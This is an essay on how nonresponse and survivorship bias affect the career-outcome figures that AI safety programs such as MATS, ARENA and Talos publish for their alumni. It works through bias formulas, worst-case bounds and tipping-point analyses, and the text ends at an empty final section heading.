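# Nonresponse and survivorship bias in tracking the careers of AI safety program alumni

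## How AI safety programs arrive at their alumni outcome figures

AI safety programs train people to work on reducing the risks of advanced AI, as researchers, engineers or policy staff. Most last between a weekend and a few months, and many publish an outcome figure, which is the share of their alumni who have reached some career result, usually a job in the field. Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, a donation appeal from the organization behind a European AI policy fellowship, gives a fairly typical figure. Between 2022 and 2025, 70% of Talos alumni (58 of 83) moved into roles "directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety".

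To interpret Talos Network's count of 58 out of 83 alumni, a reader needs to know who the 83 are, how many of them Talos reached, how many answered (if there was a survey at all), when, and what kind of role counts. The appeal gives little of this information beyond the period. It also mentions an alumni network of over 100 professionals, and an earlier Talos appeal on the funding platform Manifund put the number of graduates at 66. The 83 might therefore be everyone who had graduated by some cutoff date, or only the alumni whose current job the staff happened to know. If the network consisted of exactly 100 former fellows, and none of the 17 outside the count had a qualifying role, the share would be 58%. Talos also matches its top fellows with paid six-month positions at think tanks and public bodies, and a reader can't tell whether fellows in these positions are counted among the 58.

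Talos runs a fellowship, which in this field usually means a period of supervised research or policy work. At LASR Labs in London, teams of three or four spend 13 weeks writing a research paper. Bootcamps teach skills full-time for a shorter period, from eight days at ML4Good to about five weeks at ARENA. Courses are lighter and mostly online. BlueDot Impact's courses take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or spread over several. In a hackathon, small teams usually spend a few days trying to build or test something.

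Funders and applicants use outcome figures to judge a program's value, so programs put the figures where those readers will look. Talos's 70% appears near the top of a request for €200,000, and LASR Labs advertises its 90% figure in a call for applications. People writing funding requests or calls for applications have little reason to say much about the alumni who never replied.

### From cohort list to percentage

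A program's *cohort* is everyone who started a given round, whether or not they finished it. In a hypothetical online course, 100 people start, 20 stop attending, and the organizers later try to survey only the 80 who finished. Ten of the 80 are no longer on the mailing list, perhaps because they signed up with a university address that has since lapsed. These ten are a *coverage gap*, meaning members of the cohort who are missing from the list or data source in use. The other 70 get the survey and 35 reply, so the *response rate*, the share of people asked who answered, is 50%. Staff read the replies and decide that 21 of the 35 work in AI safety.

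The percentage the course publishes depends on the *denominator*, the group it is a percentage of. The same 21 people are 60% of those who answered, 30% of those asked, 26% of those who finished and 21% of those who started. None of these is likely to be the true share for the cohort, because none takes account of what the other 65 people went on to do. Publishing 60% as the figure for "our alumni" assumes that the missing people resemble the respondents, while publishing 21% assumes that none of the missing people works in the field.

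Two kinds of error can affect this figure. *Nonresponse bias* arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't, so the respondents' figure differs from the figure for everyone asked. If alumni with safety jobs are more likely to reply, 60% is too high even for the 70 who got the survey. *Survivorship bias* arises from counting only people or programs that passed a later filter, such as finishing the course. The 20 who stopped attending would be missing from the result even if everyone surveyed replied.

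Later steps drop fewer alumni from the count. An alumnus can return the survey but skip the question about work, or staff can misread a vague job title. The announcement's writer may also leave out the newest cohort because its members have had no time to find jobs, which is reasonable only if the announcement gives the cutoff.

### Asking on the last day

The simplest way to keep nonresponse low is to survey participants before the program ends. ARENA, a bootcamp in machine learning skills for safety research, does this and publishes a report after each round. For its seventh round, in January and February 2026, ARENA surveyed all 29 participants before the start and again on the last day. In the closing survey, participants rated out of ten how much stronger a position the program had left them in and how sure they were that AI safety was the right field. They also described their career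 plans. Fourteen said they were applying for jobs in the field, eleven planned to apply, and four were already in a hiring process, one of them as a direct result of the program.

Even this report has inconsistent counts. Its summary lists 24 people as applying or planning to apply, while the body lists 25. The extra person is probably a participant who had part-time alignment work and did not plan to go full-time. Most questions have 29 answers, but the one about being in a stronger position has 27. Two people may have skipped it, or the 27 may be left over from ARENA's report on the previous round, which covered 27 participants and used a nearly identical sentence. The 14 people who gave the top rating are 52% of 27 or 48% of 29, so the discrepancy hardly affects the result.

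The main limit of a last-day survey is its timing, because on the last day most people have plans and few have new jobs. ARENA's eighth round, in May and June 2026, started with 27 people, and ARENA reported on the 26 who finished. Six held confirmed full-time positions in AI safety, six were in hiring processes, eight were applying, five planned to apply and one was heading for a neighboring field. With all 26 answers counted, one could report that 96% (25) had or were pursuing an AI safety job, that 23% (six) had one, or that nobody found a confirmed full-time position during the program, since all six had secured theirs before it began.

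To its credit, ARENA did not publish the 96%, and it disclosed the timing of the six offers. It also disclosed the timing for its fifth round, in 2025, when 8 of 28 participants held offers at the end. ARENA noted that most of the eight already had their offers when they arrived, and came because the material would help them do the job. The fourth round, in 2024, shows how much the setting contributes to the high response rate. That year, 12 of 33 participants (36%) answered a separate feedback form about one week of the curriculum, although they had spent weeks in the same office as the staff.

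| Round | People covered | Confirmed full-time safety job or offer | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 (autumn 2024) | 33 | 4 | 24 |
| ARENA 5.0 (spring 2025) | 28 | 8, most from before the start | 19 |
| ARENA 6.0 (autumn 2025) | 27 | 4 | 23 |
| ARENA 7.0 (early 2026) | 29 | none listed | 24 or 25, plus 4 in hiring processes |
| ARENA 8.0 (early summer 2026) | 26 | 6, all from before the start | 13, plus 6 in hiring processes |

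In total, 22 of 143 people (15%) left with a confirmed job or offer, and a good number of them already had it when they arrived. Roughly 70% left intending to apply. A funder would most like to know how those applications turned out, but a survey on the last day is too early to find out.

### Asking later, or looking people up

A survey sent a year or two after the program ends can ask about the jobs alumni actually hold, which makes the answers more useful. But it usually gets fewer responses, because alumni have moved on and have no obligation to reply. When the research fellowship MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds in 2024, 46% completed the survey.

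Staff can also search LinkedIn, personal websites and publication lists for each name. BlueDot did this, alongside a survey, for the people on its 2022 course. This doesn't require alumni to cooperate, but it depends on them having a public profile, keeping it current, and describing their work in a way an outsider can classify.

Public information, including what programs publish themselves, also goes out of date. ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a page from a research fellowship in Cambridge, lists 27 former fellows with their employers. It lists one of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but a profile higher on the same page has her working at Microsoft. ERA has supported more than 200 fellows and fairly presents the list as a spotlight on alumni who work on risks from frontier AI, without giving a percentage. Treating the 27 as a sample of the 200 would introduce survivorship bias, because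 fellows were included for having relevant jobs.

### What counts as working in AI safety

Even with complete data, a program must define the outcome it is counting. In the 2024 survey, MATS counted internships and independent research along with employment. For its fourth round, ARENA classified participants as "conducting alignment research" only if they were currently doing it full-time, whether independently, as an intern or mentee, or in a job. Staff applied this rule using participants' CVs and warned that there might be mistakes. Stating such a rule takes one footnote and at least lets readers compare two programs and see why their numbers differ.

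In its call for the round starting in January 2027, LASR Labs put the share of past participants who "have gone on to work in AI safety/security" at 90%, without giving a denominator, date or method. "Gone on to work" could cover someone who took a safety job for four months and then left the field, as well as someone still in it. The next sentence of the call mentions alumni who continued with their supervisors or do safety research in PhD programs, but it is unclear whether the 90% includes them. LASR Labs gave the same figure in its call for the summer 2026 round. The figure could well be accurate, since LASR's cohorts are small and staff may know where nearly everyone went. If so, they could easily publish the count.

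According to BlueDot Impact's home page in November 2026, 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. The time window is clear, and "graduates" suggests that the denominator excludes people who didn't finish, but "impactful" is not defined. BlueDot counts more than 10,000 alumni, so 25% of them would be more than 2,500 people. According to the same page, "only a few thousand" people are working to make AI go well. Unless BlueDot trained a very large part of the field, either the 25% refers to a much smaller group than all alumni, or "impactful" includes many roles outside AI safety. Both are plausible (BlueDot also teaches biosecurity).

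### An audit of 17 programs

In 2026, an impact evaluator who was new to the field and had no stake in any of the programs reviewed the public evidence for 17 AI safety programs, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, Talos, BlueDot and ERA. The evaluator used AI to find and extract claims, then checked every figure against the live page. Two programs published a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims, two published methodological caveats beside the headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had published a comparison with similar people who had not taken part, or set its outcome measures before a cohort ran.

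These counts cover only what programs publish. Some programs know more than they put online, and funders have made assessments that they keep private. The figure of two out of 17 also needs some care, because a program that has never surveyed its alumni has no response rate to publish, and the audit does not give the number of programs that had run a survey. The figures for LASR Labs, Talos and BlueDot do appear on the programs' own pages much as the audit describes them, with as little supporting detail.

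The audit also found that the highest percentages tended to appear in recruitment posts and donation appeals, which gave the least detail, while programs that wrote full reports, such as MATS and ARENA, gave more modest figures and mentioned their limitations. Some of this difference may arise simply because a program needs a method before it can write a methods section. The evaluator also suggested that programs with more funding tend to be less rigorous. AI Safety Camp, on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had commissioned and published an external assessment, whereas BlueDot had raised $35 million and published the 25% figure. With only 17 programs, the pattern is weak, and MATS, which is both well funded and among the more open, doesn't fit it. A program short of money also has more reason to commission an assessment.

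Several programs gave different figures for the same thing in different places. The evaluator attributed this to evidence being updated over time. Figures can also differ within a single document. The summary of ARENA's report on its eighth round lists 30 offers, while a later section lists 35 people selected. Soon after the audit appeared, ML4Good, which was not among the 17, published an assessment previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and an attempt to extrapolate to the alumni who had not answered.

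## Nonresponse bias: how large the error can be

Seventy-two alumni from the first four rounds of MATS (winter 2021-22 to summer 2023), or 46%, completed its 2024 survey. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or control (preventing harm from systems that don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, bringing the share working on alignment or control to 78%. During or since the program, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong, and 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS. One respondent worked on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful).

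MATS specified "78% of respondents", so applying the result to all alumni requires knowing how many did not respond. MATS gave no total, but the 72 respondents were 46% of alumni, which implies a total of about 157 (155 to 158, allowing for rounding). So about 85 alumni did not respond. The 78% corresponds to 56 of the 72 who did.

### The bias identity

Nonresponse bias depends on how many people did not answer and on how much they differ from those who did. Call the nonresponse rate *m*, the outcome figure among respondents *R*, and the figure among nonrespondents *N*. The true figure *T* for everyone asked is the average of *R* and *N*, weighted by the size of each group:

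$$T = (1 - m)R + mN$$

The bias is the respondents' figure minus the true one:

$$R - T = R - (1 - m)R - mN = m(R - N)$$

The nonresponse bias in a survey average equals the nonresponse rate times the difference between the respondents' average and the nonrespondents' average. Groves and Couper (2002) derive this formula in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*. It also applies to percentages, because a percentage is an average in which each person counts as one or zero.

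For MATS, *m* is 85/157, or 54%, and *R* is 78%. *N* is unknown. If it is 40%, about half the respondents' figure, then 34 of the 85 nonrespondents do alignment work. Adding the 56 respondents who do gives 90 people out of 157, or 57%. The formula gives the same result, since 78% would be too high by 0.54 times 38 points, or about 20.5 points.

Checking the identity on real alumni requires knowing the outcomes of the people who did not answer. *Examination of the Relationship between Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (Olson and Kennedy, 2006) uses a survey of University of Maryland graduates for whom the university had records of donations, grades and alumni association membership. Of the 1,559 respondents, 37.4% had donated to the university, compared with 25.4% of the 3,167 nonrespondents. Multiplying the 67% nonresponse rate by the 12-point difference gives a bias of 8 points, which matches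 the gap between the respondents and the whole sample, of whom 29.4% had donated. The error for association membership was smaller in points but larger in proportion, with 14.2% of respondents being members compared with 9.3% of the whole sample.

The same survey had almost no bias on grades. Among respondents, 61.0% had received at least one D or F, compared with 62.1% of the whole sample. Nonrespondents differed from respondents in their attachment to the university but hardly at all in how many had bad grades. Having a job in AI safety is probably more like donating than like getting a bad grade, because it also tends to go with attachment to the organization sending the survey.

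### Why a low response rate does not prove bias

The bias is the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents, so it can be small when either is small. Groves and Couper illustrate this with household spending on clothing. Respondents spend an average of $201 a quarter and nonrespondents $228. The survey average is too low by $1.35 if 95% of people respond, and by $10.80 if 60% respond. If nonrespondents spend $501 instead, the errors grow to $15 and $120. So a survey with a 95% response rate can have a larger error than one with a 60% response rate if its nonrespondents differ more from its respondents ($15 versus $10.80).

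This version of the identity treats everyone as either a respondent or a nonrespondent by nature. In reality the same alumnus might answer a two-minute survey in March and ignore a long one in August. Koch and Blohm (2016), in *Nonresponse Bias*, a guideline from the German social science institute GESIS, give a second form that allows for this. Each person has some chance *p* of answering, and the bias is approximately

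$$\frac{\text{Cov}(p, y)}{\bar{p}}$$

where *y* is the outcome (one for alumni in the field, zero for the rest) and the denominator is the average chance of answering, which is the expected response rate. The covariance on top measures how far *p* and *y* go together. It is positive if people in the field are more likely to answer. If it is zero, there is no bias at any response rate, apart from chance.

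This formula also works for the MATS example. If 90 of the 157 alumni do alignment work and 56 of them answered, their response rate was 62%. Of the other 67, 16 answered, or 24%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the covariance is the share doing alignment work times the share not doing it times the gap between the two response rates, which is 0.573 × 0.427 × 0.383, or about 0.094. Dividing by the overall response rate of 0.459 again gives a bias of 20.5 percentage points.

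The second form is often easier to judge. Few people can estimate what share of MATS nonrespondents do alignment work, but they may have a view on how much more likely alumni in the field are to answer a MATS survey. For the true share to be 57%, alumni in the field would have to be 2.6 times as likely to answer as the others. In Maryland, alumni association members were 1.6 times as likely to answer as non-members (49.4% against 30.2%), and donors were 1.5 times as likely as non-donors. With a ratio of 1.6, the MATS share would be about 68%. However, a university's alumni association is only a rough guide to a small research fellowship, where ties may be much stronger.

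Koch and Blohm describe two ways a covariance can arise. The outcome can directly affect whether people respond, as when people who read poorly skip a written survey on literacy. Or a third factor can affect both, as when interest in politics makes people more likely to answer an election survey and also affects how they vote. Both are possible among alumni. They may reply because they have good news to report, or because they have friends in the field who also helped them find a job.

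### Response rates and bias across many surveys

Researchers can measure nonresponse bias directly when a register or an earlier interview contains information about the people who did not answer. Robert Groves collected such studies in a 2006 meta-analysis. According to Koch and Blohm, it showed that much of the variation in bias was between estimates from the same survey, as with donations and grades in Maryland, and not between surveys with different response rates. In 2008 Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compiled 59 studies and found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias, as the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) reports.

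In two comparisons, extra effort to reach people raised the response rate but changed few results. The Pew Research Center ran its usual five-day poll, with a response rate of 25%, and compared it with a longer and more rigorous version that reached 50%. On 77 of 84 items the results were statistically indistinguishable, and on the other seven they differed by 4 to 8 points. In Germany, a supplement to the 2008 General Social Survey raised the response rate from 40% to 63% and changed the results for only a few variables.

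These findings are reassuring for general opinion polls, but I would be slow to extend them to alumni surveys. Even Pew's better survey got no response from half the people it sampled, so the two versions may agree because both missed the same sort of person. Also, most questions in a general poll have little to do with whether someone likes answering polls. An alumni survey asks people about their success in a field on behalf of an organization that wants them to succeed in it, so how well they have done may affect whether they respond.

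Koch and Blohm conclude that a survey's response rate alone does not show whether its results can be trusted. Consistent with this, the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to analyze nonresponse bias when they expect a response rate below 80%, but a low rate does not disqualify the survey. By that standard, the MATS survey, with a response rate of 46%, would need such an analysis, as would nearly any survey that a safety program sends a year or more after the program ends.

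Lafférs et al. (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, also found that the estimated bias differed greatly between questions. They applied their statistical model to the American National Election Studies, assuming 65% nonresponse. The correction was moderate for questions on unemployment and the national economy, and indistinguishable from zero for those on the death penalty and trust in the media. They present the results as an illustration because another model could give different corrections.

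### Three kinds of missing answers

Whether a program can correct its outcome figure depends on why the answers are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases. An imaginary MATS alumnus can illustrate each one, although strictly the cases describe patterns across many people.

Alice never saw the survey because her email provider lost the message, for reasons unrelated to her or her career. If all the missing answers were like hers, they would be *missing completely at random*, and the 72 respondents could be treated as a random sample of the 157 alumni.

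Bruno took part in the first round, and MATS has only his old university address. First-round alumni are less likely to get the survey than those from summer 2023. They may also differ in how many work in the field, because they have had longer to find a job or leave one. But among first-round alumni, those whose addresses no longer work are just as likely to do alignment work as those who replied. Bruno's answer is therefore *missing at random*, which means its absence is random only among people who are alike on a trait MATS has on record, in this case their round. MATS can correct for this by giving more weight to the first-round alumni who did reply.

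Chen now works at a trading firm. He read the survey invitation but didn't reply because he didn't want to tell MATS that he had left the field. A friend from the same round, with the same degree, joined a safety team and replied within the hour. Chen's answer is *missing not at random*, meaning that he didn't reply because of the career outcome the survey asks about, and nothing in MATS's records distinguishes him from his friend.

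The National Research Council gives real examples of the second and third cases. In a 2005 survey on adult education, women were more likely to respond than men, and weighting the answers by sex corrected for this. Volunteers are more willing to answer surveys than other people, so they probably became increasingly overrepresented in surveys of volunteering as response rates fell over the years. The usual adjustments can't remove this bias because the difference persists within demographic groups.

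A program cannot tell from its respondents' answers alone whether the alumni who didn't respond are more like Bruno or Chen. Researchers usually assume they are like Bruno. Kline and Santos (2013), in *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions*, write that this assumption "owes more to convenience than plausibility". They tested it in one case, using US tax records for people who gave no valid earnings in a 1973 survey. Among people with the same demographic traits, those with very high or very low earnings were the most likely to have no valid answer. Showing that respondents match the cohort in age or education does not help much, because Peytcheva and Groves (2009) found that bias in demographic traits did not predict bias in the answers a survey was meant to collect.

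### Worst-case bounds

*Worst-case bounds* assume nothing about the alumni who didn't respond. If none of the 85 does alignment work, the MATS share is 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all of them do, it is 141 out of 157, or 90%. The true share lies between these bounds if the respondents answered correctly.

Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, worked out such bounds for a range of survey problems. For a percentage, the distance between the bounds always equals the nonresponse rate, so it is 54 points for MATS. In their example, a long-running US survey of young people, 78% of those who reported their employment status in 1991 had a job, the same headline figure as for MATS. Only 18.4% of the original sample was missing, so the true share had to lie between 64% and 82%.

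The response rate matters even though it predicts bias poorly, because it limits how large the bias can be. If a program hears from 95% of its alumni, its bounds are 5 percentage points apart, whatever the other 5% are doing.

The lower bound is also useful by itself. Groves and Couper point out that nonresponse alone can't make a count of respondents too high, since nonrespondents can only add to it. If the answers are accurate, at least 56 alumni of the first four MATS rounds were doing alignment work in 2024. A funder who would have paid for 56 such people doesn't need to know about the other 85, but would still need to know how many would have done this work without MATS.

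*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) recommends a figure close to the midpoint of the bounds when a program must publish a single number and knows nothing about its silent alumni. For MATS, the midpoint is 63%, which could be wrong by at most 27 points in either direction, while 78% could be too high by 42 points. Using the midpoint amounts to assuming that half of the silent alumni do alignment work, which would be far too high for some programs, such as an online course with thousands of students.

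The usual complaint about worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski give the example of a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from summer 2024, which reached 1,532 voters after calling more than 113,000, a response rate of 1.4%. The newspaper gave a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points. By Dominitz and Manski's formula, which also allows for the worst possible nonresponse bias, the margin is about 49 points, so we would learn practically nothing from the poll. Kline and Santos object that such bounds allow for patterns of nonresponse that most researchers would find implausible. It is hard to imagine that all 85 MATS alumni who didn't respond had left alignment, or that all of them were still in it.

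Horowitz and Manski defend the bounds as a "domain of consensus", a range that people can accept whatever they believe about the missing answers. This seems right, but for MATS people can agree only that the share is between about a third and nine tenths. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the alumni who didn't respond, and it is better to state that assumption openly.

### Tipping points

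A *tipping-point analysis* calculates how different the missing people would have to be from respondents to overturn a conclusion. Readers can then judge whether a difference that large is plausible. The table below shows the preliminary calculations for MATS. The last column is the response rate of alumni in alignment work divided by that of all other alumni.

| Silent alumni in alignment work | Total, out of 157 | True share | Relative likelihood of answering |
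|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (0 of 85) | 56 | 36% | 6.3 |
| 20% (17) | 73 | 46% | 4.0 |
| 40% (34) | 90 | 57% | 2.6 |
| 60% (51) | 107 | 68% | 1.6 |
| 78% (66) | 122 | 78% | 1.0 |
| 100% (85) | 141 | 90% | 0.4 |

The claim that most alumni of the first four rounds were doing alignment work looks fairly safe. A majority of the 157 alumni is 79, so the claim is true if at least 23 of the 85 who didn't respond (27%) were doing alignment work. It is false only if alumni in alignment work were at least about three and a half times as likely to respond as the others, which would be a much stronger effect than the one in Maryland. The claim that at least 70% were doing alignment work is less safe. It is true only if at least 54 of the 85 (64%) were, and it is false if alumni in the field were just over one and a half times as likely to respond.

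Kline and Santos propose a related method that covers the cases between the usual assumption and the worst case. It assumes that some fraction of the alumni who didn't respond could have any outcome, while the rest resemble the respondents. If the fraction is zero, the answers are missing at random and the MATS share is 78%. If it is a quarter, the share lies between 67% and 81%, and if it is a half, between 57% and 84%. If it is one, the range is the same as the worst-case bounds. A program could publish these ranges in two lines of text and let readers choose the fraction they find plausible.

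Tipping-point analyses are rare, even in fields with far more statisticians. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* (Eriksson, 2026) reviewed 61 medical studies that used patients' own reports of their health and discussed missing data in their methods. None reported a tipping-point analysis, and 24 stated no strategy for the missing answers. The calculation is harder for medical outcomes because they are often scores on a scale. For an outcome figure like MATS's, it takes only subtraction and division, once the program has published how many people it asked and how many answered.

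### Sampling error, false answers and skipped questions

Nonresponse bias does not shrink as the sample grows, unlike sampling error, which is the chance difference between a random sample and the population it comes from. If MATS had ten times as many alumni and the same kinds of people stayed silent in the same proportions, the bias in the 40% example would still be 20.5 points. MATS surveyed all its alumni, so it had no sampling error in the ordinary sense. But even if the answers were missing completely at random, the 72 respondents could by chance include too many people in the field. The standard margin of error for 72 people drawn from 157 is about 7 points either way. For a bootcamp with 27 participants, a few chance absences can affect the result as much as a systematic difference between those who respond and those who don't.

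False answers are a separate problem, because they distort the figure even when everyone responds. In the Maryland survey, 60.7% of those who answered the question about bad grades had received a D or an F, but only 45.5% admitted it. Nonresponse bias on that question was about one percentage point, and the error from false answers was about 15. On donations, nonresponse caused the larger error; 40.6% of those who answered had donated, and 41.4% said they had. Sakshaug, Yan and Tourangeau (2010), in *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection*, found the same general pattern in an alumni survey: false answers were usually the larger problem for undesirable traits, and nonresponse for desirable or neutral ones. Alumni of a safety program see working in AI safety as desirable, so nonresponse is probably the larger problem in tracking their careers. Some exaggeration is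 still likely. In Maryland, 15.9% of those who answered the question about the alumni association were members, but 23.2% said they were.

Job categories can also mislead when alumni answer truthfully. Three MATS alumni, two of whom replied too late for the statistics, chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". MATS published their job descriptions, and one of them was working on startups meant to boost AI safety. Other categories could overstate involvement in safety work. "Conducting alignment research independently" could cover anything from full-time work on a grant to a few evenings a month, so the 29% in that category are harder to interpret than the 49% who were working or interning.

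Skipped questions can change the denominator from one line of a report to the next. In the 2024 survey, 54% of respondents (39 people) had applied for a job and passed the first round of interviews. MATS reports that 64% "of those who shared more details" accepted an offer. If all 39 shared details, 25 people accepted an offer, or 35% of all respondents. If only 25 shared details, 16 people accepted, or 22% of all respondents.

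MATS handled blanks differently in an analysis of its 2025 alumni survey, which had 123 respondents. It counted a blank as a "no", so someone who skipped the question about funding after the program was counted as having received none. MATS describes the survey as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the program's impact. But the funding and publication percentages may not be upper bounds, because counting blanks as "no" lowers them while the skew raises them. Without the number of blanks, a reader can't tell which effect is larger.

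## Engagement: why some alumni answer and others do not

*Engagement* is how closely an alumnus stays in touch with a program and its community, for example by coming to events or replying to messages. Engaged alumni are, almost by definition, more likely to answer a survey. This makes an outcome figure too high only if engaged alumni are also more likely to have that outcome.

The analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey does not separate engagement from success when it warns of a skew toward "engaged/successful alumni". It is one of 31 analyses in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), which is dated May 10 and names no author. The analyses draw on MATS's internal records (applications, mentor evaluations and survey data), so whoever wrote them was probably on the staff or working for MATS. But they are planning notes that recommend changes to MATS's admissions for autumn 2026, and MATS may not stand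 behind every number.

The MATS analysis breaks down 106 of the 123 respondents by their latest round. Summed across rounds, 101 of the 106 (95%) worked at an AI safety organization and 86 (81%) at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced AI models. At least one of these numbers looks wrong, because together they imply that at least 76% of the 106 fall into both categories. Safety staff at a lab might count twice, but that much overlap is unlikely, and the analysis itself gives "50–80%+" as the share at safety organizations. The 95% is therefore not reliable enough to quote, even as the figure for respondents.

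The description of the respondents as engaged is more believable, although the analysis gives no response rate and doesn't compare them with alumni who did not respond. Of the 106, 33 had most recently taken part in the eighth round, which probably ran in mid-2025, around the time of the survey, so they had had little time to lose touch. *Response Rates & Non-Response Bias in ECA Survey Work*, from the US State Department's Bureau of Educational and Cultural Affairs, reports a similar pattern among alumni of the bureau's exchange programs. A survey covering mainly the last six years of one program got a 62% response rate, while a survey reaching back 12 years in another program got 18%. The programs also differed in other ways, so time may not explain the whole gap.

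### Lost, ignored or refused

Alumni may stay silent because the message never arrived, because they saw it and ignored it, or because they decided to refuse. The bureau classes people who missed or forgot a survey as passive nonrespondents, and people who deliberately opted out as active ones. It regards passive nonrespondents as similar to respondents, and active ones as the greater risk. If that is right, a program with many dead email addresses has a lower risk of bias than one whose alumni read the invitation and delete it.

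*Designing and Implementing a Career Retrospective Web-based Survey* (Morgan, Marshall and colleagues, 2009) describes a career survey of graduates from five library science programs in North Carolina that took over an hour to complete. In a pilot with 721 graduates, 31% completed it. The researchers then asked 400 of the others, picked at random, why they hadn't, using a separate questionnaire sent with a five-dollar bill and followed by up to eight phone calls. Of the 144 who replied, 31% said they had not had time, 19% had forgotten and 17.5% had never received the letter. Only 6% said they were not interested, and 1% did not trust the study to keep their data confidential.

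Refusal may be more common than the few cases in these answers suggest. 256 of the 400 never gave a reason, and people who refuse one survey may well refuse the next. Some who said "no time" may also have meant "not interested".

The University of Maryland's records give a better view of refusers. Olson and Kennedy used them to compare the 595 people who refused with the 1,398 whom callers never reached.

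| University records | Respondents | Never reached | Refused | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had donated | 37.4% | 26.5% | 24.6% | 29.4% |
| Alumni association member | 14.2% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 9.3% |
| Had received a D or F | 61.0% | 62.2% | 62.8% | 62.1% |

Most of the difference in participation between donors and non-donors arose after someone answered the phone. Callers reached 73% of donors and 69% of non-donors, and 56% of the donors they reached took part, compared with 41% of the non-donors. The gap was wider between alumni association members (68%) and non-members (43%).

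Even so, the people callers never reached were closer to the refusers than to the respondents in both donations and membership. This doesn't fit the bureau's view of passive nonrespondents. It also doesn't fit an earlier result that Armstrong and Overton cite from mail surveys, where people who could not be contacted resembled respondents more than they resembled other nonrespondents. Some of the Maryland alumni may have seen an unfamiliar number and let the phone ring, which is closer to ignoring a survey than to never receiving it.

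The Maryland comparison also leaves some people out, because the alumni office had contact details for just over half of the 20,000 graduates the researchers sampled. If graduates who lose touch also stop updating their addresses, the least engaged were missing before anyone made a call. A safety program that surveys only its current mailing list has the same coverage gap.

### Interest in the topic

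The usual account of why people agree to a survey is *leverage-saliency theory*, which Robert Groves, Eleanor Singer and Amy Corning set out in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (2000). A survey request has features such as its topic, sender, length and any payment. A feature's *leverage* is how strongly it pushes a particular person toward or away from answering. Its *saliency* is how prominent it is in the request. Someone bored by the topic might still answer for $20, but not if the email mentions the money only at the end and he stops reading halfway.

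Suppose a fellowship emails its alumni with the subject line "Where has your AI safety career taken you?" The recipients include Chen, the imaginary alumnus who now works at a trading firm, and his friend on a safety team. The friend works in AI safety every day, the fellowship helped him get there, and replying might lead to a useful introduction. Chen gave up that career, and he may expect disapproval or an attempt to win him back. Because the subject line emphasizes AI safety work, which is where the two differ most, the friend will probably reply and Chen probably won't.

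A subject line like "Two minutes on what you do now, whatever it is" would put more emphasis on the survey's length, which matters to both men in much the same way. It might lose a few enthusiasts, but it should bring the two groups' response rates closer together. By the covariance formula, this reduces the bias even if the overall response rate stays the same.

In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko explain that the theory implies refusals will bias survey results if the topic affects people's decision to answer. The theory also predicts that paying people will narrow the gap in response rates between those who are interested in the topic and those who are not.

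The Maryland results fit the theory. The callers introduced the survey as one of University of Maryland alumni, which emphasized the recipient's tie to the university, and Olson and Kennedy think this helped draw in donors and association members. In the North Carolina study, varying the sender's name on the 400 envelopes made no significant difference to completion rates. Some envelopes carried only the name of the study, while others added the graduate's library program or the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. However, a name on an envelope is easy to overlook, and with about 133 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

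### When the silent alumni are the successful ones

Some alumni may not respond because they are doing well, though people tend to assume that missing alumni did worse than the rest. An alumnus who is starting a safety organization may have no time for a long questionnaire. If many alumni are in this position, the survey will underestimate the share working in AI safety. The effect on rare outcomes could be greater. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey wrote that Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". If that person had been too busy to reply, the survey would have missed one of the program's most important results.

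Successful alumni may also think they don't need to reply. *Knocking on Doors to Discover Why People Don't Respond to Surveys*, an account of a study by the American Institutes for Research, describes people who ignore government surveys because they believe the government already has the information. An alumnus who works with his former mentor might assume the program knows where he is.

Unhappy alumni may be keen to answer because they want to complain. Their answers would lower the program's ratings, and also the job figure if they are unhappy because they never found a job. At least a few such people answered the 2024 survey. One told MATS that the program had left them feeling out of place in the AI safety community. Another had spent years applying for safety jobs and was starting to doubt that they would have much impact.

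Alumni in sensitive jobs may not want to disclose their work. Someone in national security might skip the whole survey or just the question about employers, so the survey would underestimate the share of alumni in government. This matters most for policy fellowships like Talos, for which a government job is a main goal. Nondisclosure can also make a program look better than it is, since alumni who work on AI capabilities may expect disapproval and not report their jobs.

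These exceptions would have to be common to outweigh the usual bias. A hypothetical program has 100 alumni, 50 of whom work in AI safety. Of those 50, 40 are engaged and answer 70% of the time, while ten are busy and answer 20% of the time. Of the 50 outside the field, five have a complaint and answer 60% of the time, while 45 have drifted away and answer 20% of the time. On average, the program gets 42 replies, 30 of them from people in the field, so it estimates that 71% of its alumni work in AI safety when only 50% do.

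Now suppose that 40 of the 50 people in the field are busy and only ten are engaged. The figure falls to 56%, which is still too high, because busy people answer at least as often as people who have drifted away. The figure would be too low only if complaints were also common. If 25 of the 50 people outside the field had a complaint, it would be 43%. It is therefore reasonable to expect engagement to inflate the measured share working in AI safety, unless a program has reason to think that most of its successful alumni are hard to reach. For program ratings, government jobs or new organizations, even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

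### Alumni surveys that found little difference

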